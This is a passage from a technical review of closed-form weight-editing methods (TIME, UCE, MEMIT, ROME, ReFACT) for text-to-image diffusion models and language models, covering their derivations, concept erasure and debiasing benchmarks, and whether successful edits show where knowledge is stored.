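| Matrices | $W_{proj}$ in several MLP blocks, one after another | $W_K$ and $W_V$ in every cross-attention layer, independently |
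| Memory keys | One averaged middle vector per fact | Text embeddings of all matched tokens |
| Memory values | Found by gradient descent | Copied from the destination prompt |
| Protection of old outputs | $C_0=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$, from Wikipedia text | $\lambda I$ |
| Usual $\lambda$ | 15,000 | 0.1 |

The two values of $\lambda$ are not comparable because MEMIT's $\lambda$ represents a number of old key-value pairs, while the effect of TIME's $\lambda$ depends on the norms of the text embeddings.

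In the appendix to their UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues show what the identity protects. Let $e_j$ be the vector with a one in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$\|W-W_0\|^2=\sum_j\|We_j-W_0e_j\|^2,$$

so the ridge penalty preserves the outputs for 768 artificial inputs, one per coordinate. They interpret the identity as a stand-in for the second moments of all the concepts in the model's vocabulary. It would be an accurate one only if text embeddings pointed equally often in every direction. Measuring the real matrix would have been cheap, since Kumari and colleagues had done it with about 1,000 captions.

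For an edit with a single pair, the formula simplifies. The output for any other embedding $x$ changes by

$$(v_*-W_0c)\,\frac{c^\top x}{\lambda+\|c\|^2}.$$

The disturbance is proportional to the plain dot product between the edited embedding and $x$, as in the linear associative memories of 1972. With several pairs, the inverse corrects for overlap among the edited embeddings, but not for their overlap with embeddings outside the two prompts.

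### The 2×2 example with a ridge penalty

The earlier example shows the cost. The old matrix is the identity, and the edit asks $(1,1)$ to return $(0,1)$. With $\lambda=0.1$,

$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}+\frac{1}{2.1}\begin{bmatrix}-1\\0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}\approx\begin{bmatrix}0.52&-0.48\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The edited input now returns about $(0.05,1)$, very close to its target. But the output for $(1,0)$, which should have stayed the same, has shrunk to about $(0.52,0)$, just over half of its stored value.

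A larger $\lambda$ reduces the damage only by weakening the edit. With $\lambda=2$, the output for the edited input moves halfway to its target, reaching $(0.5,1)$, and the output for $(1,0)$ falls to $(0.75,0)$. MEMIT's formula also moved the edited input's output halfway, but it left the output for $(1,0)$ unchanged because its $C_0$ recorded that the layer used that direction. In this example, an edit with the ridge penalty changes the output for $(1,0)$ half as much as the output for the edited input, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

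### One matrix for all the layers

Because the targets are copied, the solution has a property that MEMIT's lacks. Every target is $W_0c_i^*$, so $W_0$ factors out of the whole expression. With the destination embeddings as the columns of $K_*$,

$$W_1=W_0A,\qquad A=(\lambda I+K_*K_1^\top)(\lambda I+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $A$ depends only on the text embeddings and $\lambda$, so it is the same for $W_K$ and $W_V$ in all 16 layers. Editing the 32 matrices is therefore equivalent to leaving them unchanged and multiplying every text embedding by $A$ before it reaches the image network.

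The formula moves the embedding of "roses" towards the embedding that "roses" has in "a pack of blue roses", and the unedited network processes the result. The calculation uses no information about how $W_K$ or $W_V$ transform "roses" in particular, so a successful edit doesn't prove that these matrices store the link between roses and red. The edit would look the same if the link were anywhere after the text encoder, or in the encoder itself.

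### Tests on 104 assumptions

Orgad and colleagues wrote a dataset of 147 edits to test the method. Each entry has a source prompt, a destination prompt, five related prompts whose images should change and five neighboring prompts whose images should not. For the edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", the related prompts include "a puppy" and "a chihuahua", and the neighboring prompts are for a cat, a bunny, a hyena, a fox and a wolf.

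They first checked whether the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 could generate the requested result when the prompt asked for it explicitly, and kept an entry only if at least 80% of those pictures passed. This left 104 entries. For each one, they edited a fresh copy of the model with $\lambda=0.1$. Each edit took about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card. They solved for the edit using the original pair of prompts and three variants that began with "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of".

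They then generated 24 pictures per prompt and used CLIP to check whether each picture better matched the source or the destination description. Efficacy is the share of pictures that come out as intended for the source prompt. Generality (called generalization in the ROME tests) is the same share for the related prompts, and specificity is the share for the neighbors.

| | Unedited model | Unedited model, attribute stated in the prompt | TIME |
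|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 98.1% | 88.1% |
| Generality | 12.3% | 94.7% | 69.0% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | – | 68.3% |

The edit usually worked on its own prompt and carried over to about two thirds of the pictures for related prompts. It also had considerable side effects, as CLIP assigned the new attribute to about 10% of the neighbors' pictures before the edit and 32% after it. The test is demanding because these neighbors are close, but the $2\times2$ example predicts this kind of leakage.

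Overall picture quality hardly changed. On 30,000 ordinary captions, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones (lower is better), went from 12.67 to 12.10. A score for how well pictures match their captions fell from 31.24 to 30.88. But these averages couldn't have revealed the damage to neighbors, because each edited model generated pictures for only about 289 captions, and few of those would have concerned the animals or objects closest to the edit.

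### What the unedited model can already draw

TIME's success on an edit correlated strongly ($\rho=0.73$) with how well the unedited model drew the same thing when prompted, because TIME uses the model's response to that prompt as its target. If the model can't draw a square pizza when prompted, its response is not a useful target. The 43 discarded entries were cases of this kind, so the scores above cover only assumptions for which the model could already draw the alternative.

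Even then, the edited model receives less information than an explicit prompt would give it. In the destination prompt, the word "blue" has its own attention key and value, which the edited source prompt lacks. This may explain part of the ten-point gap in efficacy.

Matching tokens also limits which edits a user can request. "A pack of roses" fits inside "a pack of blue roses", but "apple" and "avocado" have no word in common. Arad and colleagues built a second dataset, RoAD, with edits of this sort, such as a new holder for a public office or one object drawn as another. To run TIME on it, they had to write longer destination prompts for the offices, and for the objects they could edit only the padding. Their own method, ReFACT, applies ROME's rank-one update to an MLP block in the text encoder. With 25 pictures per prompt and a larger CLIP model as the judge, the results were:

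| Dataset | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME's dataset | Unedited model | 4.3% | 6.2% | 95.7% |
| | TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 76.0% |
| | ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 79.2% |
| RoAD | Unedited model | 1.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% |
| | TIME | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% |
| | ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% |

TIME's scores on its own dataset broadly match the original ones, so they don't depend much on the choice of judge. ReFACT did better everywhere. Its advantage in specificity was small on TIME's dataset and large on RoAD, which TIME wasn't designed for. One of TIME's failures shows crosstalk between words. Editing "ice cream" to "strawberry ice cream" also changed the color of plain ice. In the destination prompt, "ice" comes after "strawberry", so the edit gave "ice" a new target too.

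Arad and colleagues attribute the difference to the part of the model that each method edits. When they tried to make TIME more like ReFACT, for instance by editing only the token that marks the end of the prompt, the overall score fell. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because ReFACT also uses a measured second-moment matrix and searches for its target by gradient descent, which takes up to two minutes per edit. TIME did better when the request was to give a celebrity glasses, because ReFACT tended to change the whole face.

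### Varying λ and leaving the attention keys alone

Orgad and colleagues chose their settings on a separate validation set of only eight entries, so differences of a few points mean little. With the extra prompt variants included, the results were:

| $\lambda$ | Generality, $W_K$ and $W_V$ | Specificity, $W_K$ and $W_V$ | Generality, $W_V$ only | Specificity, $W_V$ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 62.3% | 55.5% | 64.9% |
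| 0.1 | 67.8% | 65.4% | 59.8% | 69.4% |
| 10 | 65.9% | 65.1% | 56.3% | 69.2% |
| 1,000 | 57.0% | 68.0% | 51.0% | 67.7% |
| 10,000 | 49.3% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 67.9% |
| 100,000 | 33.1% | 74.5% | 31.6% | 74.9% |

They present $\lambda$ as a way to trade generality for specificity, and illustrate it with an edit that puts cows on a beach. At low values, the edit also puts goats on the beach. High values prevent this, but the edit then fails for paintings of cows. On the validation set, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10,000 lowered generality by more than 18 points and raised specificity by only about one. The $2\times2$ example suggests a poor trade, since $\lambda$ shrinks wanted and unwanted changes together, but it would also predict a larger gain in specificity. The solution became numerically unstable for $\lambda$ below 0.01.

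Editing $W_V$ alone at $\lambda=0.1$ lowered generality by eight points and raised specificity by four. Most of the effect therefore came through the attention values, which fits their role in governing appearance. Changing the attention keys as well helped the edit generalize, and editing both gave the best combined score.

Work on personalization reached the opposite conclusion about the keys. *ConceptSplit* (2025) taught a generator several new concepts from a few pictures each and measured how sharply attention focused as denoising went on. Changing the key projection, alone or together with the value projection, produced noisy attention maps, so the method trains only the value projection. These results are compatible because TIME copies keys that the model already produces for an ordinary prompt, whereas training on a few pictures can produce keys unlike those the model normally produces.

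Orgad and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the text encoder towards the same attention keys and values that TIME targets. Each edit took ten minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for TIME, and many of the resulting images were incoherent. Fine-tuning's best harmonic mean of generality and specificity was 52.1%, compared with 66.6% for TIME. Because the targets were the same, TIME's advantage came from how it reached them.

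### Several edits at once

Many edits can be made at once by adding up their terms in the least-squares problem, as in MEMIT. Orgad and colleagues applied 82 edits to one model this way, with $\lambda$ raised to 1,000. Efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, at least as good as for single edits. Specificity fell to 47%, so more than half of the neighbors' pictures took on the new attribute.

MEMIT lost about ten points on neighboring facts after 10,000 edits to GPT-J. The two tests are too different for a direct comparison, but TIME's edits had to share far fewer dimensions. A memory key in GPT-J has 16,384 entries, and each fact uses one key. A text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 entries, and each edit adds an embedding for every token in its prompt. Prompts for neighboring objects therefore almost inevitably share directions with some of the edits.

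Edits also affected one another. When Orgad and colleagues changed the model to draw more women as software developers, it also drew more women as CEOs. They suggested adjusting $\lambda$ for each edit or finding a different form of regularization. Gandikota and colleagues, who included two of TIME's three authors, took the second approach in UCE. They objected that the ridge penalty restrains changes equally in all directions and so can't single out the concepts most at risk, and they added a list of concepts whose outputs the edit should preserve.

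## UCE: from changing an assumption to erasing a concept (2023 to 2024)

TIME changes what a generator draws when the prompt leaves something open. To erase a concept, an edit must also stop the generator from drawing something the prompt names. Gandikota and colleagues released Unified Concept Editing (UCE) in 2023 and published it at WACV, a computer vision conference, in 2024. They wanted one method that could remove artists' styles, suppress nudity and correct social stereotypes, because a deployed generator has all these problems at once. Such a method has to make many edits to the same matrices, and TIME had damaged neighboring concepts most when it made many edits at once.

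### Two lists and one solve

The user of UCE supplies two lists of text embeddings. The first, $E$, holds the concepts to edit, each with a target output $v_i^*$. The second, $P$, is the *preservation set*, whose outputs the edit should leave as they were. The new matrix minimizes the squared error on both:

$$W_1=\arg\min_W\sum_{i\in E}\|Wc_i-v_i^*\|^2+\sum_{j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_0c_j\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

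$$\sum_{i\in E}(W_1c_i-v_i^*)c_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}(W_1c_j-W_0c_j)c_j^\top=0,$$

and collecting the terms in $W_1$ gives

$$W_1=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}W_0c_jc_j^\top\Big)N^{-1},\qquad N=\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top.$$

UCE evaluates this formula for $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers. An edit takes less than a minute.

The formula requires inverting $N$, which is impossible when the lists are short, because their embeddings can't span all 768 dimensions of the text embedding space. With one erased artist and 50 preserved ones, at least 717 independent directions are orthogonal to every listed embedding. The objective does not depend on what $W$ does along those directions, so infinitely many matrices minimize it, including some that would turn most other words into nonsense.

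Gandikota and colleagues solve this by adding the canonical directions $e_1,\dots,e_{768}$, one artificial input per coordinate, to the preservation set. If each is scaled by $\sqrt\lambda$, they add $\lambda I$ to $N$, which guarantees an inverse, as the ridge penalty did for TIME. This also settles the ambiguity. If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every listed embedding, then $Nu=\lambda u$ and the formula gives $W_1u=W_0u$, so the edit doesn't change the output for $u$.

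More than 768 names could span the whole space without the identity term, but they might cover some directions very thinly. Inverting $N$ would then magnify small errors, so adding a small multiple of the identity remains useful even with long lists.

### The 2×2 example with a preserved input

The running example shows what one entry in the preservation set is worth. The old matrix is the identity, the edit asks $(1,1)$ to return $(0,1)$, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, as it was for TIME. Now put $(1,0)$ in the preservation set. Then

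$$N=\begin{bmatrix}2.1&1\\1&1.1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_1\approx\begin{bmatrix}0.92&-0.84\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The edited input returns about $(0.08,1)$, almost as close to its target as TIME's $(0.05,1)$. The output for $(1,0)$ is now about $(0.92,0)$, compared with $(0.52,0)$ under TIME. The remaining error comes from the ridge penalty. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the matrix that ROME's formula gave, which satisfies both requests exactly.

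The protection increases the edit's effect on $(0,1)$, which is on neither list and now returns $(-0.84,1)$, compared with $(-0.48,1)$ under TIME. Adding $(0,1)$ to the preservation set as well would weaken the edit, because the edited input is the sum of the two preserved ones and no matrix can satisfy all three requests. The solution would then be a compromise, returning about $(0.35,1)$ for the edited input and $(0.68,0)$ for $(1,0)$.

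Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, worked out the general rule for a single edited embedding $c$. The output for a preserved embedding $p$ moves by the following fraction of the distance that the edited output moves:

$$\frac{|c^\top N^{-1}p|}{c^\top N^{-1}c}.$$

In the example this fraction is 0.08, compared with 0.5 for TIME. They attribute such shifts to the correlation between edited and preserved concepts, but correlation alone doesn't cause them. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are strongly correlated, yet the fraction falls to zero as $\lambda$ does. Kohonen and Ruohonen's condition applies here too, so exact preservation requires only linear independence. A listed concept shifts either because of the ridge penalty or because the listed embeddings are linearly dependent, as they must be once they outnumber the dimensions.

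Concepts on neither list changed less in experiments than the example suggests. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, varied the number of preserved artists, and examined images in the styles of 100 artists on neither list. These images changed less as more artists were preserved, and hardly at all with 500 or more. Artists' names evidently share enough directions that protecting some also protects the rest.

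### Erasing by substitution

Nothing in the formula deletes anything. To erase a concept, the user picks a *destination concept* with embedding $c_*$, and the target is whatever the old matrix returned for it:

$$v_i^*=W_0c_*.$$

The destination for the name of Kelly McKernan, an artist whose style Stable Diffusion imitates, is "art", so a prompt that asks for McKernan's style should produce a picture in no particular style. The destination for "nudity" is the empty prompt. Gandikota and colleagues call this second use *moderation*, but it differs from the first only in its target.

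At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion normally predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt, and then amplifies the difference between the two predictions. This technique, *classifier-free guidance*, makes pictures follow their prompts more closely. If the attention key and value for "nudity" match those of the empty prompt, the word itself should contribute little to the difference that guidance amplifies.

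TIME paired up the words that its two prompts had in common, which restricted the choice of destination. UCE removes this restriction by pairing the last token of the concept with the last token of the destination, so the two need not share any words. This works best when the last token carries most of the meaning, as it does in "Van Gogh".

Sending many concepts to one destination carries a risk, which the solution makes visible. Suppose that every listed concept goes to "art" and the preservation set is empty. All the targets are then the same vector, $W_0c_*$, and if the embeddings span the space, the formula without canonical directions becomes

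$$W_1=W_0c_*\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_i\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

This matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it maps every input to a multiple of the output for "art", and the image network can hardly distinguish between words. Only the preservation set and the canonical directions prevent a long list of erasures from producing this result.

### The reduction to TIME

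Gandikota and colleagues present UCE as a generalization of TIME and MEMIT, and derive both from it in an appendix. To recover TIME, they remove all real concepts from the preservation set and keep only the scaled canonical directions. These directions contribute $\lambda I$ to $N$ and $\lambda W_0$ to the other bracket, which gives TIME's ridge solution.

When UCE runs without a preservation set, its formula reduces exactly to TIME's, though the two methods apply it to different pairs. Results from such runs therefore can't count as evidence for the preservation term.

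### The reduction to MEMIT

For the second derivation, put the edited embeddings side by side as the columns of $K_1$, with targets $V_1$, and the preserved embeddings as the columns of $K_P$. Let $V_P=W_0K_P$ hold the outputs to preserve, and write $W_1=W_0+\Delta$. The equation for the minimum is then

$$(W_0+\Delta)(K_1K_1^\top+K_PK_P^\top)=V_1K_1^\top+V_PK_P^\top.$$

At this point the appendix brings in an assumption modeled on MEMIT's. If the preservation set contains most of the concepts that the model knows, it argues, then $W_0$ minimizes the error $\|WK_P-V_P\|^2$ and therefore satisfies the normal equation

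$$W_0K_PK_P^\top=V_PK_P^\top.$$

Subtracting this from the line above, with $R=V_1-W_0K_1$, leaves

$$\Delta=RK_1^\top(K_1K_1^\top+K_PK_P^\top)^{-1}.$$

This is MEMIT's update, with $K_PK_P^\top$ in the place of $C_0$.

The algebra is correct, but the assumption is redundant. Since $V_P = W_0K_P$ by definition, the normal equation becomes $W_0K_PK_P^\top=W_0K_PK_P^\top$, which is true of every matrix and every preservation set.

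In MEMIT the corresponding step looks like a real claim, because Meng and colleagues let $V_0$ stand for the properties that the layer memorized in pretraining. Without their assumption that the layer is at a least-squares optimum, the same subtraction leaves an extra term:

$$\Delta\,(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)=RK_1^\top+(V_0-W_0K_0)K_0^\top.$$

The last term would repair old facts that the layer stored badly, but nobody can compute it because $V_0$ is unknown. Assuming that training was optimal sets the term to zero, so the assumption amounts only to a decision to leave the old outputs alone.

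An editor can make that decision without any theory of training. Ask for a change $\Delta$ that alters the outputs for the old memory keys as little as possible and closes the gaps on the new ones:

$$\min_\Delta\;\|\Delta K_0\|^2+\|\Delta K_1-R\|^2.$$

The derivative is zero when $\Delta K_0K_0^\top+(\Delta K_1-R)K_1^\top=0$, which rearranges to MEMIT's update without using $V_0$. Gupta and colleagues start from this objective in their account of ROME and MEMIT, although they still introduce the layer as a linear associative memory. Replacing the objective's second term with the condition $\Delta k_*=v_*-W_0k_*$ gives ROME's update in the same way. The derivation requires only that $C_0$ be invertible. In GPT-2 XL, this means that the preserved inputs must include 6,400 linearly independent ones, which Wikipedia text easily supplies.

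Written like this, the three batch methods differ in the matrix that represents the outputs to keep:

| Method | $C_0$ in the update | Inputs it protects |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$ | A sample of ordinary text |
| TIME | $\lambda I$ | All directions equally |
| UCE | $\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top+\lambda I$ | A chosen list, and weakly everything else |

UCE generalizes MEMIT only in a loose sense, because MEMIT's $K_0$ can hold any inputs, including a list of artists. Each formula therefore contains the other as a special case.

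The choice of inputs does matter in practice. MEMIT's text sample includes the edited subjects with their outdated values, which is why its edit in the $2\times2$ example stopped halfway. A UCE user normally leaves the edited concept out of the preservation set, so nothing in the set pulls the edit back toward the old output. If the set contained most of the model's concepts, as the appendix supposes, it would include the one to erase, which would weaken the edit in the same way.

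### A solve for any linear layer

If the derivation needs no stored pairs, it applies to any linear layer. Given an input, a new output and some inputs to protect, the formula would edit a matrix $W_0$ of random numbers just as well as a trained one. The fact that an edited matrix returns its targets is therefore not evidence that the layer was a memory of facts or styles.

For UCE's erasures the point is sharper still. Every target has the form $W_0c_*$, so $W_0$ factors out, as it did for TIME. With the destination embeddings as the columns of $K_*$,

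$$W_1=W_0A,\qquad A=(K_*K_1^\top+K_PK_P^\top+\lambda I)(K_1K_1^\top+K_PK_P^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

A program could therefore compute the entire erasure from the text encoder and the user's lists, before anyone had trained the image-generating network.

UCE's formula can also be applied outside cross-attention. Flux doesn't have the separate cross-attention of older generators, so Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to the embedding layers of Flux's text encoders. Averaged over ten kinds of object, a classifier's accuracy on pictures of the erased kind fell from 90.6% to 23.9%, and its accuracy on the other kinds fell by 2.2 points.

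The algebra doesn't guarantee that the picture will change as intended. The same solve would work on a matrix of random numbers, but no later layer would have learned to use that matrix's outputs.

### Erasing ten kinds of object

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides erasure methods into fine-tuning, closed-form edits and interventions made while the model runs. UCE's main rival in its own tests was ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), a fine-tuning method introduced a few months earlier in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023).

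ESD keeps a frozen copy of the denoising network, $\epsilon_0$, and trains a second copy, $\epsilon_\theta$, for 1,000 steps. For a noisy latent $x_t$ and the concept's embedding $c$, the training target is

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_0(x_t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_0(x_t,c)-\epsilon_0(x_t)\big].$$

The bracket is the difference that the concept makes to the predicted noise, and $\eta$ sets how strongly to push the other way. So ESD steers away from a concept, whereas UCE steers toward a substitute. One version, ESD-x, trains only the cross-attention weights. The other, ESD-u, trains the rest of the U-Net and leaves cross-attention alone. (A sentence in the UCE paper has this the wrong way round.)

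The test used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognized classes from the ImageNet collection. Gandikota and colleagues erased one class at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 500 pictures of every class. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, then had to name the object with its first guess. After a good erasure it rarely recognizes the erased class but does as well as before on the other nine. These are results from 2023, in percent:

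| Erased class | Erased class: unedited | UCE | ESD-u | Other nine: unedited | UCE | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 15.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 85.1 | 90.3 | 64.5 |
| Church | 73.8 | 8.4 | 54.2 | 78.7 | 80.2 | 71.6 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 14.8 | 10.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 51.5 |
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 49.4 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 2.6 | 12.6 | 78.2 | 79.8 | 63.2 |

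UCE erased the target classes more thoroughly than ESD-u and disturbed other content less. The gap was largest for churches, where ESD-u tended to remove crosses and tinted windows but leave the building. When UCE erased all ten classes together in a further run, the classifier recognized 4.0% of the pictures, and the score for how well ordinary pictures match their captions fell slightly, from 31.32 to 31.02.

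These numbers are impressive, but the object experiments didn't test what was new in UCE's objective. Gandikota and colleagues ran them without a preservation set, to see how much an edit would interfere by itself, and they show that UCE's formula reduces to TIME's in that case. The results show that TIME's equation, given a destination concept instead of a longer prompt, can erase an object with little harm to nine others. Those nine were easy to leave unharmed, since a French horn has little in common with a tench or a gas pump. TIME's specificity had been much worse in a test where the neighbors of a dog were a wolf and a fox.

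UCE and ESD-u differ both in which weights they change and in how they change them, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. ESD-x would have been the closer match. The figures for the unedited model and ESD-u are also repeated from the earlier ESD paper, which may be why accuracy on the other classes appears to rise after nine of the ten UCE edits, in one case by five points. Erasing one class should not make another easier to recognize, so a difference in how the two sets of pictures were generated seems likelier than a real improvement.

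Cassette players are a poor test, since even the unedited model scored only 15.6% on them. When Zhang and colleagues reran the benchmark in 2026, they also accepted "tape player" as a correct answer, and the unedited model's score rose to 78%. UCE did worse in their version: erased classes were still recognized 7.8% of the time, and accuracy on the others fell by 6.7 points. Most of the remaining recognition came from golf balls, at 56%, because the released code edits only the last token, replacing "ball" with "sphere", and images of a "golf sphere" still look like golf balls.

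### Nudity and artists' styles

For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues used 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection designed to provoke inappropriate pictures, and counted exposed body parts with an automatic detector. UCE reduced the count by 49%, similar to ESD-x, while ESD-u reduced it by 64%. The ESD paper had reported an 83% reduction for ESD-u, from 796 to 134, so the percentages evidently depend on the details of the measurement. The ranking makes sense because many of the prompts never mention nudity, and an edit to cross-attention changes the response to a prompt only to the extent that the prompt's embeddings overlap with the edited one. Gandikota and colleagues had already recommended ESD-u for nudity for this reason.

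UCE's gentler edit changed the images generated from ordinary captions less than ESD did. The perceptual distance (LPIPS) between images from the edited and unedited models was 0.12 for UCE, 0.18 for ESD-x and 0.23 for ESD-u.

UCE's third use, *debiasing*, tested the preservation term more directly. Adding the term to TIME lowered the average deviation from an even split between men and women across professions from 0.44 to 0.31. UCE's full procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the targets, lowered it to 0.22.

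Erasing artists' styles is the hardest test of UCE's solve. Gandikota and colleagues erased varying numbers of artists from a list of 1,000, preserved the rest, and measured general quality on ordinary captions. In these 2023 results, the caption-matching score fell from 31.32 before editing to 30.08 after 100 erasures and 21.06 after 500, while the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) rose from 14.49 to 15.09 and then 72.40. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general visual abilities. A simpler explanation comes from the formula. UCE changes only $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the U-Net, but each name moved from the preservation set to the erasure list brings them closer to the rank-one matrix that maps every word to the output for "art".

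## Does a successful edit show where knowledge is stored? (2023 to 2026)

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to identify the middle MLP blocks of GPT, changed a fact by editing one of those blocks, and concluded that the model stores facts there. If an edit to $W_K$ and $W_V$ removes Van Gogh's style from an image generator, the algebra of the edit doesn't show that the model stores the style in those matrices, because the same calculation works on a matrix of random numbers. Experiments could support that conclusion if edits worked at the locations identified by causal tracing and failed elsewhere.

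### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged across many facts, tracing effects and edit success peaked in roughly the same layers. These averages can agree even if the tracing result for a particular fact does not predict where to edit that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared tracing effects and edit success one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

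They took 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completed correctly. For each statement, they restored the MLP outputs five layers at a time and recorded what share of the lost probability came back. They then edited the same fact with ROME at nine layers, from the first to the last, and measured what share of the possible rise in the new object's probability each edit achieved.

If tracing correctly locates a fact, edits should work better at layers where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative ($-0.13$), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked.

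Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in edit success the choice of layer explains, and how much more the tracing effect adds:

| Edit | Score | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact (ROME) | Original prompt | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert a false fact (ROME) | Paraphrases | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Insert a false fact (ROME) | Neighboring facts | 1.1% | 1.5% |
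| Erase the true fact (ROME) | Original prompt | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Erase the true fact (MEMIT) | Original prompt | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Force the true fact on a corrupted prompt (fine-tuning five layers) | Original prompt | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The first row is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. The 94.7% presumably reflects the failure at that last layer. Paraphrases are a fairer test because their scores vary more, but tracing adds only 2.4 points there, which is still very little for a method meant to find the fact.

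For the last row, Hase and colleagues tried to find a connection between tracing and edit success by designing an editing task that resembled causal tracing as closely as possible. It used the same noise on the subject and had the same correct answer as its goal. Tracing then added 3.2 points, the most in any of their tests on the original prompt. Even in that task, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose the layer.

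The finding held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE questions, and for a different localization method that sets activations to zero. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so the explanation isn't simply that every fact is spread thinly across the network. The study covered only short English prompts and two models of at most six billion parameters.

### The weaker claim

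An edit can work in a layer that doesn't hold the fact because each layer adds its output to the same hidden state, so a large enough addition in one layer can override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a given fact and that some of them happen to. They admit that this is puzzling, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers arbitrarily ruins a transformer.

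They still consider causal tracing useful for showing where hidden states carry information about a fact during a run, which they treat as a different question from where to intervene. It also helped identify the subject's last token as important, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. They therefore defend a claim about how information flows through the model, but give up the claim that particular weights store facts. Even the token result rests on averages, because they did not repeat the fact-by-fact comparison for tokens.

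### Edits at random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, challenged the inference that a successful edit shows where knowledge is stored by asking how well an edit would work at a randomly chosen location.

Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. The existing method inference-time intervention trains a simple classifier on each head's output, selects the 16 heads whose classifiers best separate true answers from false ones, and adds a fixed vector to those heads' outputs. Wang and Veitch first confirmed that the intervention works much better at the selected heads than at 16 random sets of 16 heads. By the usual standards, that would be good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

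They then replaced the fixed vector with the best edit they could find, a rank-one change to the attention output matrices. They trained it on pairs of truthful and false answers and restricted it to act only through a given set of heads. This edit did about as well as the same training with no restriction when it used the selected heads, and often when it used random heads, so the selected heads' earlier advantage came from using a poor edit. Five of 24 single heads picked at random also matched the unrestricted result, although the classifiers had rated none of the five highly.

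A successful edit shows that the behavior can be changed from that location, but this is close to a tautology. The opposite extreme would be to require proof that no other location would work. Wang and Veitch allow that useful notions of localization may lie between these two, but they see none that would count a location as special when a random one does equally well. They did find that the selected heads had a slight advantage when the model only had to rank given answers rather than write its own.

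The result doesn't transfer directly to ROME, because truthfulness is a broad tendency rather than a fact about one subject. ROME also passed a version of this test, since its edits were less effective at other tokens. But ROME also uses gradient descent to find its memory value, and a good optimizer can make up for a poorly chosen location.

### ReFACT: the same edit in the text encoder

Image generators allow a more direct check because TIME and ReFACT edit different networks that were trained separately. TIME changes the image network, while ReFACT (Arad et al.) applies ROME's update to the CLIP text encoder.

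ReFACT builds its memory key as ROME does but finds the memory value differently. ROME searches for a value that makes a new word more probable. That method doesn't suit the CLIP encoder, which summarizes the whole prompt in a final vector and doesn't predict words. Arad and colleagues therefore looked for a value that moves this vector to the position the edit requires.

Let $s$ be the prompt to edit ("The President of the United States"), $x_1$ the target ("Joe Biden"), and $x_2,\dots,x_N$ a set of contrasting texts, which includes the old answer ("Donald Trump") and unrelated captions. Write $E(x)$ for the encoder's final vector and $E_v(s)$ for the final vector when $v$ replaces the MLP output at the subject's last token. The memory value is

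$$v_*=\arg\min_v\frac{\exp\|E_v(s)-E(x_1)\|}{\sum_{j=1}^N\exp\|E_v(s)-E(x_j)\|}.$$

The fraction shrinks as the edited prompt's vector approaches the target's and moves away from the others. Gradient descent finds $v_*$ in at most 100 steps, and ROME's formula then inserts the pair. Minimizing the distance to the target without contrasting texts worked less well. Using a picture as the target also worked less well, partly because a single picture also specifies details such as pose and hair.

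On both test datasets, ReFACT's edits were more reliable and more specific than TIME's. The method changes 0.24% of the generator's parameters, and 90 edits made one after another worked almost as well as single ones.

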